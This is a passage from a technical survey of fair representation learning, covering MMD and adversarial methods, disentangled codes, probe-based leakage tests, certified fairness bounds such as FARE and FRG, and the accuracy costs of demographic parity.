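k(z, z′) = exp( −γ · ‖z − z′‖² )

The penalty compares similarity within the groups with similarity across them:

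MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k across groups)

If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar to members of the other group as to their own, and the three terms cancel. With this kernel and enough data, the reverse also holds, so the penalty reaches zero only if the distributions are identical. The full objective to maximise is

(sum of the bounds L) + α · (sum of log q(y | z)) − β · MMD.

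Unlike the penalty in the prototype method, the MMD detects differences between groups whose averages are equal. Suppose everyone in group 0 has the code 0.5, while half of group 1 has 0 and the other half has 1. With γ = 1, the MMD is 1 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.779, or about 0.13, so training would keep pushing the groups together.

Comparing every pair of people is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the kernel with 500 random features. When there are more than two groups, they compare each group's codes with those of the whole population.

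### Results on German, Adult and Health

Louizos and colleagues used the three datasets and the data splits of Zemel and colleagues. They write that the protected attribute is age in Adult and gender in German, the reverse of what Zemel and colleagues used, but their plot of the Adult codes colours men and women differently. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, noticed that several papers name age for Adult while citing Zemel and colleagues, who specify gender. The protected attribute in Adult is therefore sex.

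Louizos and colleagues measured how much information about A remained in Z by training two probes, models that predict A from Z. They used a linear probe (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a random forest). They also measured discrimination, the gap between the groups' average predictions.

On the Adult dataset, the prototype method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but a random forest could still recover sex from its codes. The fair autoencoder removed more information about sex and kept most of the accuracy. Adding the MMD penalty reduced discrimination considerably.

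On the German dataset, neither probe found much information about A in any method's codes, but the prototype method still discriminated more than the autoencoders. The dataset is a weak test because it covers only 1,000 people.

On the Health dataset, only 15% of patients went to hospital, and every classifier predicted that nobody would, so accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the codes are. Both probes could detect age without the penalty, but only the random forest did better than guessing once the penalty was added. The same was true for the prototype method.

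There was no trade-off in a fourth experiment, where A was irrelevant to the task. The task was to recognise which of 38 people was in a photograph, and A was the direction of the light, which took five values. The linear probe's accuracy at identifying the direction of the light fell from 96% to 57%, while accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% to 85%.

### Training against an adversary

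A fixed formula such as the MMD is one way to detect differences between groups. Another is an adversary that learns to predict A from Z while the encoder learns to make it fail. Edwards and Storkey proposed this in the same year as the fair autoencoder. Their loss is

α · (error in rebuilding X) + β · (adversary's success at predicting A) + γ · (error in predicting Y).

The encoder, decoder and predictor minimise the loss while the adversary maximises it. The adversary's success is the average log-probability it assigns to the true group. Training alternates between the two sides, one small step at a time.

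Edwards and Storkey compared the adversarial method with the prototype method on Adult and on about 100,000 American hospital records. The task on the hospital data was to predict readmission, and the protected attribute was whether the patient was Caucasian. They scored each method by accuracy minus t times discrimination, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every value on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values on Adult and for values up to about 2 on the hospital data.

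Edwards and Storkey also found the training unstable. If the adversary is too good, the encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve, and if the adversary is too poor, the signal is uninformative. Pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, sometimes helped, but they had no theory of when this works.

Madras and colleagues changed what the adversary maximises:

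(share of group 0 it identifies) + (share of group 1 it identifies) − 1

The adversary's score on the new measure equals 1 − 2 × (its error rate averaged over the two groups). For the best possible adversary, this score is also the limit on the gap in approval rates that any later user can create, so lowering the score lowers the limit. The log-probability that Edwards and Storkey used can mislead when one group is much larger. An adversary that always names a group with 90% of the people is usually right, but its score on the new measure is 0.

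The same approach works for equalized odds if the adversary also receives the outcome Y and its score sums its success over each combination of group and outcome. On the Adult dataset, Madras and colleagues found that the adversary designed for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the allowed gap was small.

Their main experiment tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks. They trained an encoder on Heritage Health records, with being over 70 as the protected attribute, and then froze it. They then trained ordinary classifiers on its codes to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that had not been used to train the encoder. These classifiers violated equalized odds about 20% less on average than classifiers trained on the original data, with a small loss of accuracy. Of the five methods compared, theirs gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks.

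Some information about age remained in the codes. A new probe predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% from always guessing the larger group and 78.7% from codes with no fairness training. In one rival model, the adversary received only the final predictions and true outcomes, not the codes. The MMD between the groups' codes in that model was about 300 times smaller than without fairness training, yet the probe's accuracy was the same 78.7%. So a very small MMD, at least with one fixed kernel, does not show that the codes contain no information about A.

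### A bound that needs no adversary

Moyer and colleagues explained why training against an adversary can fail. The information in Z about A is

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A before seeing Z, and H(A | Z) is what remains afterwards. An adversary's prediction error estimates the remaining uncertainty. No adversary can have a lower average error than H(A | Z), but a poor one can have a much higher error. The adversary therefore gives a lower bound on the leak, and a weak adversary makes the leak look small.

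In the extreme case of the applicants by the river, location and home together reveal the group completely, so the leak is 1 bit. But a linear adversary can do no better than a coin flip, so its estimate of the leak is zero. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) adds that the gap between the true leak and the adversary's bound can be arbitrarily large when the choice of adversaries is restricted, as it always is in practice.

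Moyer and colleagues derived an upper bound instead. Their encoder sees only X, so Z can hold information about A only through X. This gives

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A).

The leak is everything Z reveals about the record, minus what it would still reveal to someone who already knew A. A decoder that receives A can estimate the second part:

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X) + (error in rebuilding X from Z and A) − H(X | A)

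Training compresses Z, which lowers the first term, while keeping the reconstruction error low. Information about A is the easiest to drop because the decoder receives A separately. A poor decoder makes the bound overestimate how much information about A remains in Z, which is safer than underestimating it. But the last term is an unknown constant that depends on the data, so training can lower the bound without revealing how much information about A is left.

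The method gives reconstruction more weight than the ordinary VAE objective does and adds a penalty on the average KL divergence between different people's codes. Its encoder needs the protected attribute A only during training, whereas the encoder of Louizos and colleagues also needs it for every new person.

Moyer and colleagues trained new neural probes to test this method, the fair autoencoder and an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted A and Y from each method's codes.

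| Method | German: age | German: credit | Adult: sex | Adult: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the larger class | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Fair autoencoder | 71.7% | 72.0% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Xie and colleagues' adversary | 81.1% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 69.8% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

On Adult, the neural network probe could identify a person's sex from the fair autoencoder's code 88% of the time. When Moyer and colleagues used logistic regression as the probe instead, it identified sex much less often, as Louizos and colleagues had reported. The new method leaked less about sex at the same accuracy on the prediction task, but the probe still identified sex from its codes about ten percentage points more often than guessing would.

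The adversarial method failed as the theory predicts. The adversary trained alongside the encoder could not predict A, but a newly trained one predicted it easily. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage Xie and colleagues reported, and suggest that their own probe may have been stronger by accident. They add that adversaries may still suit some problems better.

The upper bound's decoder can also be hard to train on complex data. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* replaces the decoder with a contrastive estimate, obtained by training a model to tell matching pairs of records and codes from mismatched ones. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) also uses contrastive learning, to avoid the instability of adversarial training.

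### Splitting the code

All these methods fix the protected attribute before training, but a data owner may not know whether a later user will need fairness by sex, age or both. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, therefore confine the protected information to known parts of the code instead of removing it. The code has a general part z and one number b_j for each protected attribute a_j. The user can make the code fair for one attribute or a combination by deleting the corresponding numbers.

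Their model, the FFVAE, maximises

E_q[ log p(x | z, b) + α · log p(a | b) ] − γ · KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · Π q(b_j) ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) ).

The α term rewards each b_j for predicting its own attribute. The γ term penalises dependence between the parts of the code, so that z does not also contain the information removed by deleting b_j. An adversary estimates this dependence by learning to distinguish real codes from codes whose parts come from different people.

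Creager and colleagues first tested the FFVAE on artificial images of simple shapes, in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. The task was to predict position without discriminating by shape. The FFVAE removed nearly all of the gap in predictions between shapes with little loss of accuracy, while the baselines reduced it by no more than about 0.05.

The FFVAE had more difficulty with real data. On statistics for 1,994 American neighbourhoods, it was generally more accurate than the baselines, though not for every combination of attributes. On more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, it found no solution with a small gap for some subgroups. The adversary did not scale to these images, so Creager and colleagues estimated the dependence another way. They also found that classifiers trained on the mean codes were more accurate but much less fair than those trained on random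 draws. Louizos and colleagues had likewise found that the noise helps to hide A.

### A separate place for the overlap

*FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) argued that a clean split is impossible when the outcome Y and the protected attribute A are correlated. If one part of the code predicts Y perfectly and another predicts A perfectly, the two parts must share at least as much information as Y and A do. If two equal groups have repayment rates of 60% and 40%, Y and A share about 0.03 bits, and training can't remove this overlap from the code without making one of the predictions worse.

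FADES adds a third part, z_R, for the information that Y and A have in common. This corresponds to the overlap that Zhou and colleagues describe. The model predicts Y from z_Y and z_R, and A from z_A and z_R. Training minimises the conditional mutual information

I( Ŷ ; Â | z_R ),

which is zero exactly when the two predictions are independent among people with the same z_R. A further penalty stops z_R from absorbing everything about Y and A, which would also bring this quantity to zero. A fourth part, z_X, holds irrelevant details such as the background of a photograph.

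Later classifiers receive only z_Y. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict smiling and the protected attribute was sex, FADES reached 91.8% accuracy and had the smallest violation of equalized odds of the six methods compared. But its rates of positive predictions still differed by 12.5 percentage points between the sexes. If z_Y were independent of A, this gap would be zero. On Adult, the gap was 16.2 points for FADES and 9.2 for the FFVAE, which was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%). Jang and Wang's method improves the balance between accuracy and equalized odds, but it does not make z_Y independent of A.

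Replacing both the z_A and z_R parts of a photograph's code with those from another photograph changed the face's apparent sex and added makeup or a moustache to match. The researchers call these images counterfactuals, although the training includes no causal model of what the same person would have looked like as the other sex.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAD-VAE*, keep the four parts but bring back the adversaries. One opponent network learns to predict Y from z_A, and another learns to predict A from z_Y. The encoder then minimises

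−( H(Ŷ | z_A) + H(Â | z_Y) ),

which makes both opponents as uncertain as possible. A separate term encourages z_R to hold the shared information and nothing else.

Ma and colleagues compared this model with earlier ones on the celebrity photographs and on UTKFace, where the task is to tell whether someone is over 35. GVAE uses classifiers to detect information in the wrong part of the code. FairDisCo penalises a different measure of dependence and doesn't use an adversary. Lower values are better for both gaps.

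| Method | Celebrities: accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap | UTKFace: accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 89.2% | 0.076 | 0.072 | 76.6% | 0.269 | 0.201 |
| GVAE | 91.9% | 0.047 | 0.131 | 81.9% | 0.204 | 0.197 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9% | 0.074 | 0.051 | 76.6% | 0.266 | 0.200 |
| FADES | 91.8% | 0.034 | 0.135 | 81.2% | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| CAD-VAE | 92.3% | 0.021 | 0.112 | 81.7% | 0.045 | 0.137 |

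CAD-VAE violates equalized odds the least on both datasets, and its accuracy is close to or above that of the best competing method. On the celebrity photographs, its parity gap is more than twice that of FairDisCo, which is much less accurate. A model can come close to satisfying equalized odds while its codes still reveal A.

The loss also has a theoretical weakness. Ma and colleagues want to minimise the information that z_A holds about Ŷ given z_R, but they leave z_R out to simplify the calculation. As they note, this means they minimise only a lower bound on that information. z_A may reveal nothing about Ŷ on its own but a great deal when combined with z_R, like location and home in the river example. The opponents can also be too weak to detect the information that remains, as Moyer and colleagues found with an earlier adversary.

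## Does the protected information really leave the representation?

An encoder's codes, Z, may still contain information about A even when the adversary used in training cannot predict A from them. Once the encoder is trained, researchers therefore train a new probe to predict A from some people's codes and test it on other people's. If the probe does better than guessing, Z still contains information about A. Otherwise, the information may be gone, or the probe may have failed to detect it.

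### What a probe can show

Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on each of the two groups, is a better score because guessing yields 50% regardless of group size.

A score above guessing proves that there is a leak, and it also shows how much harm the leak could do. Suppose a probe has a balanced accuracy of 60%. A lender could approve exactly the people whom the probe assigns to group 1, and the gap in approval rates would be

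2 × 60% − 100% = 20 percentage points.

A better probe might produce a larger gap, so the score is only a lower bound on the worst gap that a later user could create. To reassure a regulator, a data owner needs an upper bound.

A probe gives only a minimum for how much protected information remains, and with a weak probe that minimum can be too low to be useful. In the fair autoencoder's codes for the Adult dataset, logistic regression found much less information about sex than a neural network did. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds random noise to part of an image model's code, reports a similar pattern. Probes with extra hidden layers recovered more of the protected attribute than simpler probes did, but still much less than probes recovered before the noise was added.

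### Fair decisions from a leaky code

Equal outcomes do not prove that a code hides A, because a classifier may ignore the information, as a lender does when it hands out loans by lottery. A model does not necessarily rely on everything its representation contains. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on biased data with one trained on balanced data. A linear probe predicted the protected attribute about equally well from all of their representations, yet the classifier trained on balanced data was much more accurate for its worst-served group. A leak matters most when the data owner plans to release the codes, because a later user may exploit information that the original classifier ignored.

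Cerrato and colleagues point out that a poor classifier can also make a representation look fair when it still contains protected information. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay a loan, a perfect classifier approves them at those rates, a gap of 20 points. A classifier that is right about half of each group and guesses at random for the rest approves 55% and 45%, a gap of only 10 points. A more accurate classifier using the same representation would bring back the larger gap.

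### Eight methods under a stronger test

To replace the handful of probes that most papers use, Cerrato and colleagues ran an automated search. Their software, a form of automated machine learning (AutoML), tries many kinds of model and settings and keeps the one that predicts A best. They applied it to eight methods on six datasets:

- COMPAS, with ethnicity as the protected attribute
- Adult and German, with sex
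- a Portuguese bank's marketing records, with age
- census income data from Alaska and from Hawaii, with race

They chose Alaska and Hawaii because AutoML predicted race there much better than linear models did, which suggested that the information would be hard to remove.

For each method and dataset, they randomly split the data 15 times. For each split, they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that predicted the outcome best with the fairness term switched off. They then retrained the model with eleven values of the fairness weight γ, from 0 to 1, and ran AutoML on the resulting codes. The experiment took about 225,000 model fits, mostly to choose settings, plus 110,000 AutoML fits.

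All eight methods made about equally fair and accurate decisions, and a larger γ generally made the decisions fairer. But the codes differed greatly in how much they revealed:

| Method | How it produces the code | AutoML's success at predicting A |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Neurons switch on or off at random | Near guessing at high γ |
| DetBinaryMI | The same without the randomness, but with rounded values | Near guessing at high γ |
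| Fair autoencoder | Random draw | Near guessing at high γ |
| Moyer and colleagues' autoencoder | Random draw | Near guessing at high γ |
| Adversarial classifier | Deterministic | Well above guessing at many or all γ |
| Deep Domain Confusion (MMD penalty) | Deterministic | Well above guessing at many or all γ |
| NVP (two invertible networks) | Deterministic | Well above guessing at many or all γ |
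| Prototype method | Deterministic in the software tested | Well above guessing at many or all γ |

On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier learned to make fair decisions, but its representations still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues conclude that such representations are not safe to distribute for other tasks.

DetBinaryMI helps find the cause because it quantises its values (rounds them to a few levels) but has no randomness. Its codes also came close to hiding A, so coarse rounding may be enough. The result for the prototype method depends on the software. Zemel and colleagues described a random assignment to prototypes, but the version Cerrato and colleagues tested always returned the same continuous numbers for the same person.

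The experiment has two weaknesses. Settings that are best for accuracy without a fairness term may not be best for hiding A, and at γ = 1 a code can hide A by containing nothing useful. Codes that stay useful may have to reveal more about A, so the good results at high γ do not contradict Moyer and colleagues' finding that a probe could still identify sex from the fair autoencoder's codes.

### The theorem about one-to-one networks

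Cerrato and colleagues expected the deterministic methods to leak because of a theorem. In an ordinary neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector b and applies a simple function σ, called the activation, to every number:

Z_i = σ( W_i · Z_{i−1} + b_i ), with Z_0 = X.

The theorem says that if σ is one-to-one, so that different inputs always give different outputs, then every layer contains all the information about A that was in the data:

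I(Z_i; A) = I(X; A) for every layer i.

The proof compares two expressions, where H again measures uncertainty:

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

If the whole network is one-to-one, each record has its own code, and anyone who knows the code can in principle work out the record. The code and the record therefore have the same entropy, H(Z) = H(X), and for the same reason H(Z, A) = H(X, A). Subtracting H(A) from both sides of the second equation gives H(Z | A) = H(X | A), so the two expressions are equal.

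This argument works for discrete data. With continuous data, stretching a variable changes its entropy, so H(Z) and H(X) can differ. The conclusion still holds because the data processing inequality applies in both directions. Z is computed from X, and X can be computed from Z, so neither can contain more information about A than the other.

For example, a network might turn the lender's two postcodes into the codes 0.500 and 0.501. These are almost identical, but they still hold 0.28 bits of information about race. Cerrato and colleagues note that codes this close together may be hard for a probe to separate. The theorem is about how much information the codes contain, and a particular probe may find less.

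### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem as published requires only the activation to be one-to-one. Cerrato and colleagues write that two different records will then always get different codes, even if the code has fewer dimensions than the record. This is false for some weight matrices, as the example of the applicants by the river shows. If location and home are written as 0 or 1, a single layer with the weights (1, 0) produces the code σ(location), which is independent of the group, although location and home together reveal it completely. This deterministic network removes the whole bit of information about the group, even with a one-to-one activation such as tanh.

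The proof therefore also requires weights that give different records different codes. Most weights do this when the dataset is finite. With the weights (1, √2), for example, the four kinds of applicant get different sums (0, 1, 1.41 and 2.41). But training can choose weights that merge records, and if the features are continuous and can vary freely, any matrix that reduces the number of dimensions must merge some of them. Merging records doesn't necessarily hide the group, though. The weights (1, 1) give northern owners and southern renters the same code, but both belong to group 0, so the code still reveals everyone's group.

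The proof also requires unlimited precision. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), never reaches 1, but a computer using standard double precision returns exactly 1 for any x above about 37, so all such inputs get the same code. Methods that round to a few values or sort people into clusters deliberately give different inputs the same code.

Another exception is ReLU, a common activation that replaces every negative number with 0 and so merges many inputs. However, if the data are discrete, I(Z; A) can take only finitely many values. A small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so gradual training has no signal for which way to adjust them. Cerrato and colleagues tested the adversarial classifier with ReLU, and AutoML's success at predicting A stayed roughly constant whatever the value of γ. The theorem does not cover this network, so one-to-one activations cannot fully explain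 the leaks.

The proof also fails if the encoder adds random noise, because the same record can then get different codes and different records can get the same one. It fails too if the encoder takes A as an input. Rank matching is deterministic, but it can remove all information about A because it treats the groups differently. It turned a 6 in one group and a 5 in the other into the same 5.5.

The theorem is therefore narrower than Cerrato and colleagues' name for it, "impossibility theorem", suggests. It explains why adding deterministic layers does not by itself remove information, but it does not show that deterministic methods must fail. The stronger evidence against the four deterministic methods is that AutoML could predict A from their codes.

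### A certificate from a limited number of codes

Testing a representation with probes can never rule out that a better probe would recover more of the protected information. McNamara et al. and Madras et al. proved that the performance of the best possible probe limits the gap any user of the representation can create, but nobody can compute that probe exactly for an ordinary neural encoder. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022) solved this by restricting the encoder to a small number k of different codes.

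Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features. Everyone who ends up in the same cell of the tree gets the same code. The tree chooses its questions to minimise

(1 − γ) · G_Y + γ · (0.5 − G_A).

Here G_Y is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in a cell who have a positive outcome. G_A uses the same formula, with p as the share who belong to one of the groups. G_Y is low when people in a cell have similar outcomes, and G_A is high when the cell mixes the groups evenly.

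With so few codes, the best probe is easy to describe. For each cell, it names the group whose members are more likely to be there. Suppose there are three cells. Group 0 is spread over them in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and group 1 in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30%. The best probe has a balanced accuracy of

½ × (50% + 30% + 30%) = 55%,

so no later classifier can create a gap of more than 10 points. Approving only the first cell produces exactly that gap.

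In practice the data owner has to estimate these proportions from a sample. Jovanović and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the size of each group, the mix of groups in every cell and the average over all cells, then combine the most pessimistic values into a single limit. With 95% confidence, no classifier that uses only the codes can have a gap above this limit, whatever its type or purpose.

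This guarantee assumes nothing about how the data are distributed or how skilled the user is, but it does require the people in the sample to be independent draws from the population in which the user will apply the codes. A certificate based on Californians may therefore not hold for Texans. The 95% confidence level refers to the random sampling, so up to one certificate in twenty may be wrong.

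On the Health data, with age as the protected attribute, a neural network trained on one set of codes had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, below the certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half to maximize accuracy and half to maximize unfairness. All stayed below the limit. Some of those trained for accuracy were less fair than the original neural network, so testing only that network would have understated the risk.

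The limits were much looser when the same codes were used to predict five medical conditions. For one condition, the most accurate codes with an observed gap of at most 20 points had a certified limit of 73 points. For codes with an observed gap of at most 5 points, the limits ranged from 12 to 57. Part of the difference between the observed gaps and the limits may be real risk, because the certificate covers every possible task, including predicting age itself.

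Limiting the number of codes also discards useful detail. On the census data, the best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points lower than with the original features. More cells keep more detail but leave fewer people in each, which widens the confidence intervals. In one example with six cells, the gap was half a percentage point and accuracy was 75.1%. One cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A regulator can read such a description directly, which is rarely possible with a neural network's code.

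### Setting the limit in advance

With FARE, the user trains an encoder and then finds out what limit it can certify. FRG, a method by Luo and colleagues, lets the user choose beforehand the largest acceptable gap ε and the acceptable probability of failure δ.

FRG first trains a variational autoencoder on most of the data, with a penalty that should keep the gap below ε. It then trains a separate adversary to predict A from the finished codes. For a binary A, the gap in the adversary's predictions is

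|Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A),

so the adversary that maximises this covariance also produces the largest gap. Finally, FRG applies the adversary to data that it has held back and calculates a confidence limit for the gap. If the limit is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not try again with another encoder on the same held-back data, because after enough attempts an unfair one would pass by luck.

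The probability that FRG releases an encoder with a gap above ε is at most δ if the data are independent draws from one population, the sample is large enough for Student's t-test, and the adversary is the best possible one. In practice the adversary is an ordinary neural network. Like a probe, it can miss a leak, and then a leaky encoder can pass. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid assuming the best possible adversary by using a bound based on mutual information, but the bound was too loose to leave the codes useful.

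The tests of FRG used Adult, Health and Californian income data, with 20 randomly drawn training sets for each setting and δ = 10%. FRG stayed within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time and found a solution at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods often exceeded the limit, especially when the task was to predict A. Some met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on new data. FARE was also reliable, but its certificates were often several times larger than the chosen ε, and FRG's codes tended to give more accurate predictions. But twenty runs are a small sample for checking a 10% failure rate, and a stronger adversary might have found more failures.

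Strict limits make the codes nearly useless. On Adult, with ε = 3.5 points and δ = 1%, FRG either found no solution or produced codes that predicted income with an AUC of 0.59 at best. In several configurations the AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

### Removing differences between group averages

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) defines success without using a probe or an adversary. Its method turns each code into a long list of cosines with random frequencies, which can represent complicated patterns in the original code. It then removes every direction in this larger space along which the groups' averages differ. If the averages were (1, 2) and (1, 0), it would delete the second coordinate. Once it has found these directions, it can clean new people's codes without knowing their A.

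Groups can have equal averages but different distributions, as the prototype method showed. KINDER can therefore also remove directions in which the groups differ in spread (order 2), asymmetry (order 3) or more complicated statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the groups match on every chosen statistic after this removal. This guarantees full independence from the protected attribute only if those statistics determine the whole distribution, which is a much stronger condition.

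They measure the remaining dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which asks whether people with similar codes also tend to belong to the same group. For n people it is

HSIC = trace(K · H · L · H) / n².

K holds the similarity between every pair of codes, and L has a 1 for each pair in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix H subtracts averages. With a suitable kernel and enough data, HSIC tends to zero only if the codes and A are independent. With two groups, HSIC is proportional to the fair autoencoder's MMD penalty.

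Mogharabin and colleagues tested this on codes that a language model produced from tweets, with the writer's dialect as the protected attribute. The table shows how much dependence remained after cleaning, as a fraction of its original value.

| Statistics removed | HSIC | Gap in averages | Gap in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

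In theory, order 1 alone should remove the gap in averages, but the measured gap barely changed. Even after order 3, more than 40% of the original HSIC remained. In a separate comparison, KINDER still did better than four earlier projection methods, with an HSIC of 0.46 against their 0.56 to 1.10.

Mogharabin and colleagues do not report how accurately a probe could predict dialect from the cleaned codes. HSIC is a poor substitute for this test, since Madras and colleagues showed experimentally that a representation can leak protected information even when its MMD is very small.

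KINDER's effect on fairness in later tasks also varied. When the task was to predict death in intensive care from hospital records, a combined measure of the gap between races fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points with KINDER in the main experiment. But when Mogharabin and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds, the gap was larger with KINDER (22.1 points) than without it (20.6).

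## What does independence cost, and what can it not guarantee?

Predictions from a representation with every trace of A removed satisfy demographic parity. If the groups have different base rates, these predictions must therefore be wrong about some people in at least one group. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

### The base-rate bound

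Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' base rates, e₀ and e₁ a model's error rates in them, and r the approval rate, which parity makes the same for both. If every prediction were right, a group's approval rate would equal its base rate. Each mistake changes the number of approvals by one, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between the two rates:

e₀ ≥ |p₀ − r| and e₁ ≥ |p₁ − r|

By the triangle inequality, going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r is at least as far as going directly:

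|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, and a lender must approve the same share of both groups. If it approves 30% of each, it can be right about everyone in the second group, but it wrongly rejects at least 20% of the first. If it approves 50%, it lends to people who will default, and they make up at least 20% of the second group. If it approves 40%, it can limit the error to 10% in each group. Whatever share it approves, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

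The sum does not weight the groups by size. If the second group makes up a tenth of the applicants, a lender that approves 50% of each group can be wrong about a fifth of the second group and still have an overall error rate of only 2%.

Approximate parity lowers the bound by the size of the remaining gap:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − (gap in approval rates)

If the gap is 5 points, the errors in the example must add up to at least 15 points. The same inequality holds for a representation if the gap is taken to be the largest that any user could create from it.

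The proof uses only the predictions, so it applies to every classifier that satisfies parity. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, complained that the results were "not really about representation learning" and pointed to earlier work by Menon and Williamson on how fairness constraints reduce accuracy. The objection is correct, and it means a better encoder cannot avoid this loss of accuracy. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) construct a randomized classifier that satisfies parity with the lowest possible error, assuming the best unconstrained classifiers are known. With more than two groups, the bound has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

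Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They added an adversary with increasing weight. The third column below shows the 19.7-point difference in base rates minus the measured gap.

| Adversary's weight | Parity gap (points) | Lower bound on summed errors | Actual summed errors | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
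| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1% |

Closing most of the gap added only 2 points to the summed errors. The network was already making many mistakes, and changing a prediction about someone whose chance of a high income is near 50% reduces accuracy only slightly. The last step added 6.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The bound barely changed, so it cannot explain the added errors.

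An invariant representation does make error rates similar across the two groups if outcomes contain little noise and the best prediction rule is nearly the same in both. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends this criterion, called accuracy parity, because a perfect predictor satisfies it regardless of base rates. On the Adult dataset, however, the difference in error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one.

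### Errors against which labels?

In this bound, an error is any prediction that differs from the recorded outcome. Suppose half of each group would really repay, but biased records show only 30% of the second group doing so. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would satisfy parity and make no mistakes. Measured against the records, however, its error rate in the second group would be 20%, which equals the bound. If the true repayment rates were 50% and 40%, 10 of those 20 points would be a real loss of accuracy. We cannot tell from the records alone which case applies.

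In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) defend criteria that treat perfectly accurate decisions as fair. They argue that a university may reasonably consider whether an applicant is likely to succeed, and that a court that convicted all criminals and nobody else should not be accused of unfairness.

McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, warns that the people who collected the labels may have discriminated, or that the labels may be accurate but reflect a long history of disadvantage. If a group reoffends more often because of such a history, a criterion that accepts the difference in rates can justify imprisoning more of the group's members and so reinforce the disadvantage.

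The court example assumes that the court knows who committed a crime. Arrest records are weaker evidence of that, as Johndrow and Lum argued about re-arrest. Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, so it inherits any bias in the labels. Demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, so McNamara and colleagues suggested that it may be more suitable when past decisions were biased. If the labels are accurate but reflect past injustice, however, the lost accuracy is real, and the question is whether equal treatment of the groups justifies the loss.

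### The cost of not trusting the data user

A representation can cost more than parity itself requires. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) notes that the best classifier built on a fair representation can at most match the best fair classifier built on the original data. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, call the difference the "cost of mistrust". They compare a lender who receives all the data and is trusted to balance accuracy and fairness with one who receives only the cleaned codes. Both minimise

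R_Y − λ · R_A,

where R_Y is a weighted rate of mistakes about the outcome. R_A is the corresponding rate if someone used the lender's decisions to guess A, so a high R_A is good. The cost of mistrust is the lowest value achievable from Z minus the lowest achievable from X. It is never negative, because anyone with the original record could compute the code and apply the same rule.

Suppose λ is zero and the cleaning gives two equally common kinds of applicant the same code. If 90% of one kind and 70% of the other would repay, a lender with the full data would approve both, so merging them adds no errors. If the figures are 90% and 30%, a lender with the full data approves only the first kind and is wrong 20% of the time. A lender who sees only the code approves everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. In general, merging people adds no errors when a lender with the full data would have made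 the same decision about all of them.

The credit bureau that cleans the data may not know the outcome. McNamara therefore derived an upper bound on the cost of mistrust:

(l_Y + λ · l_A) × (average distance between a record and its cleaned version)

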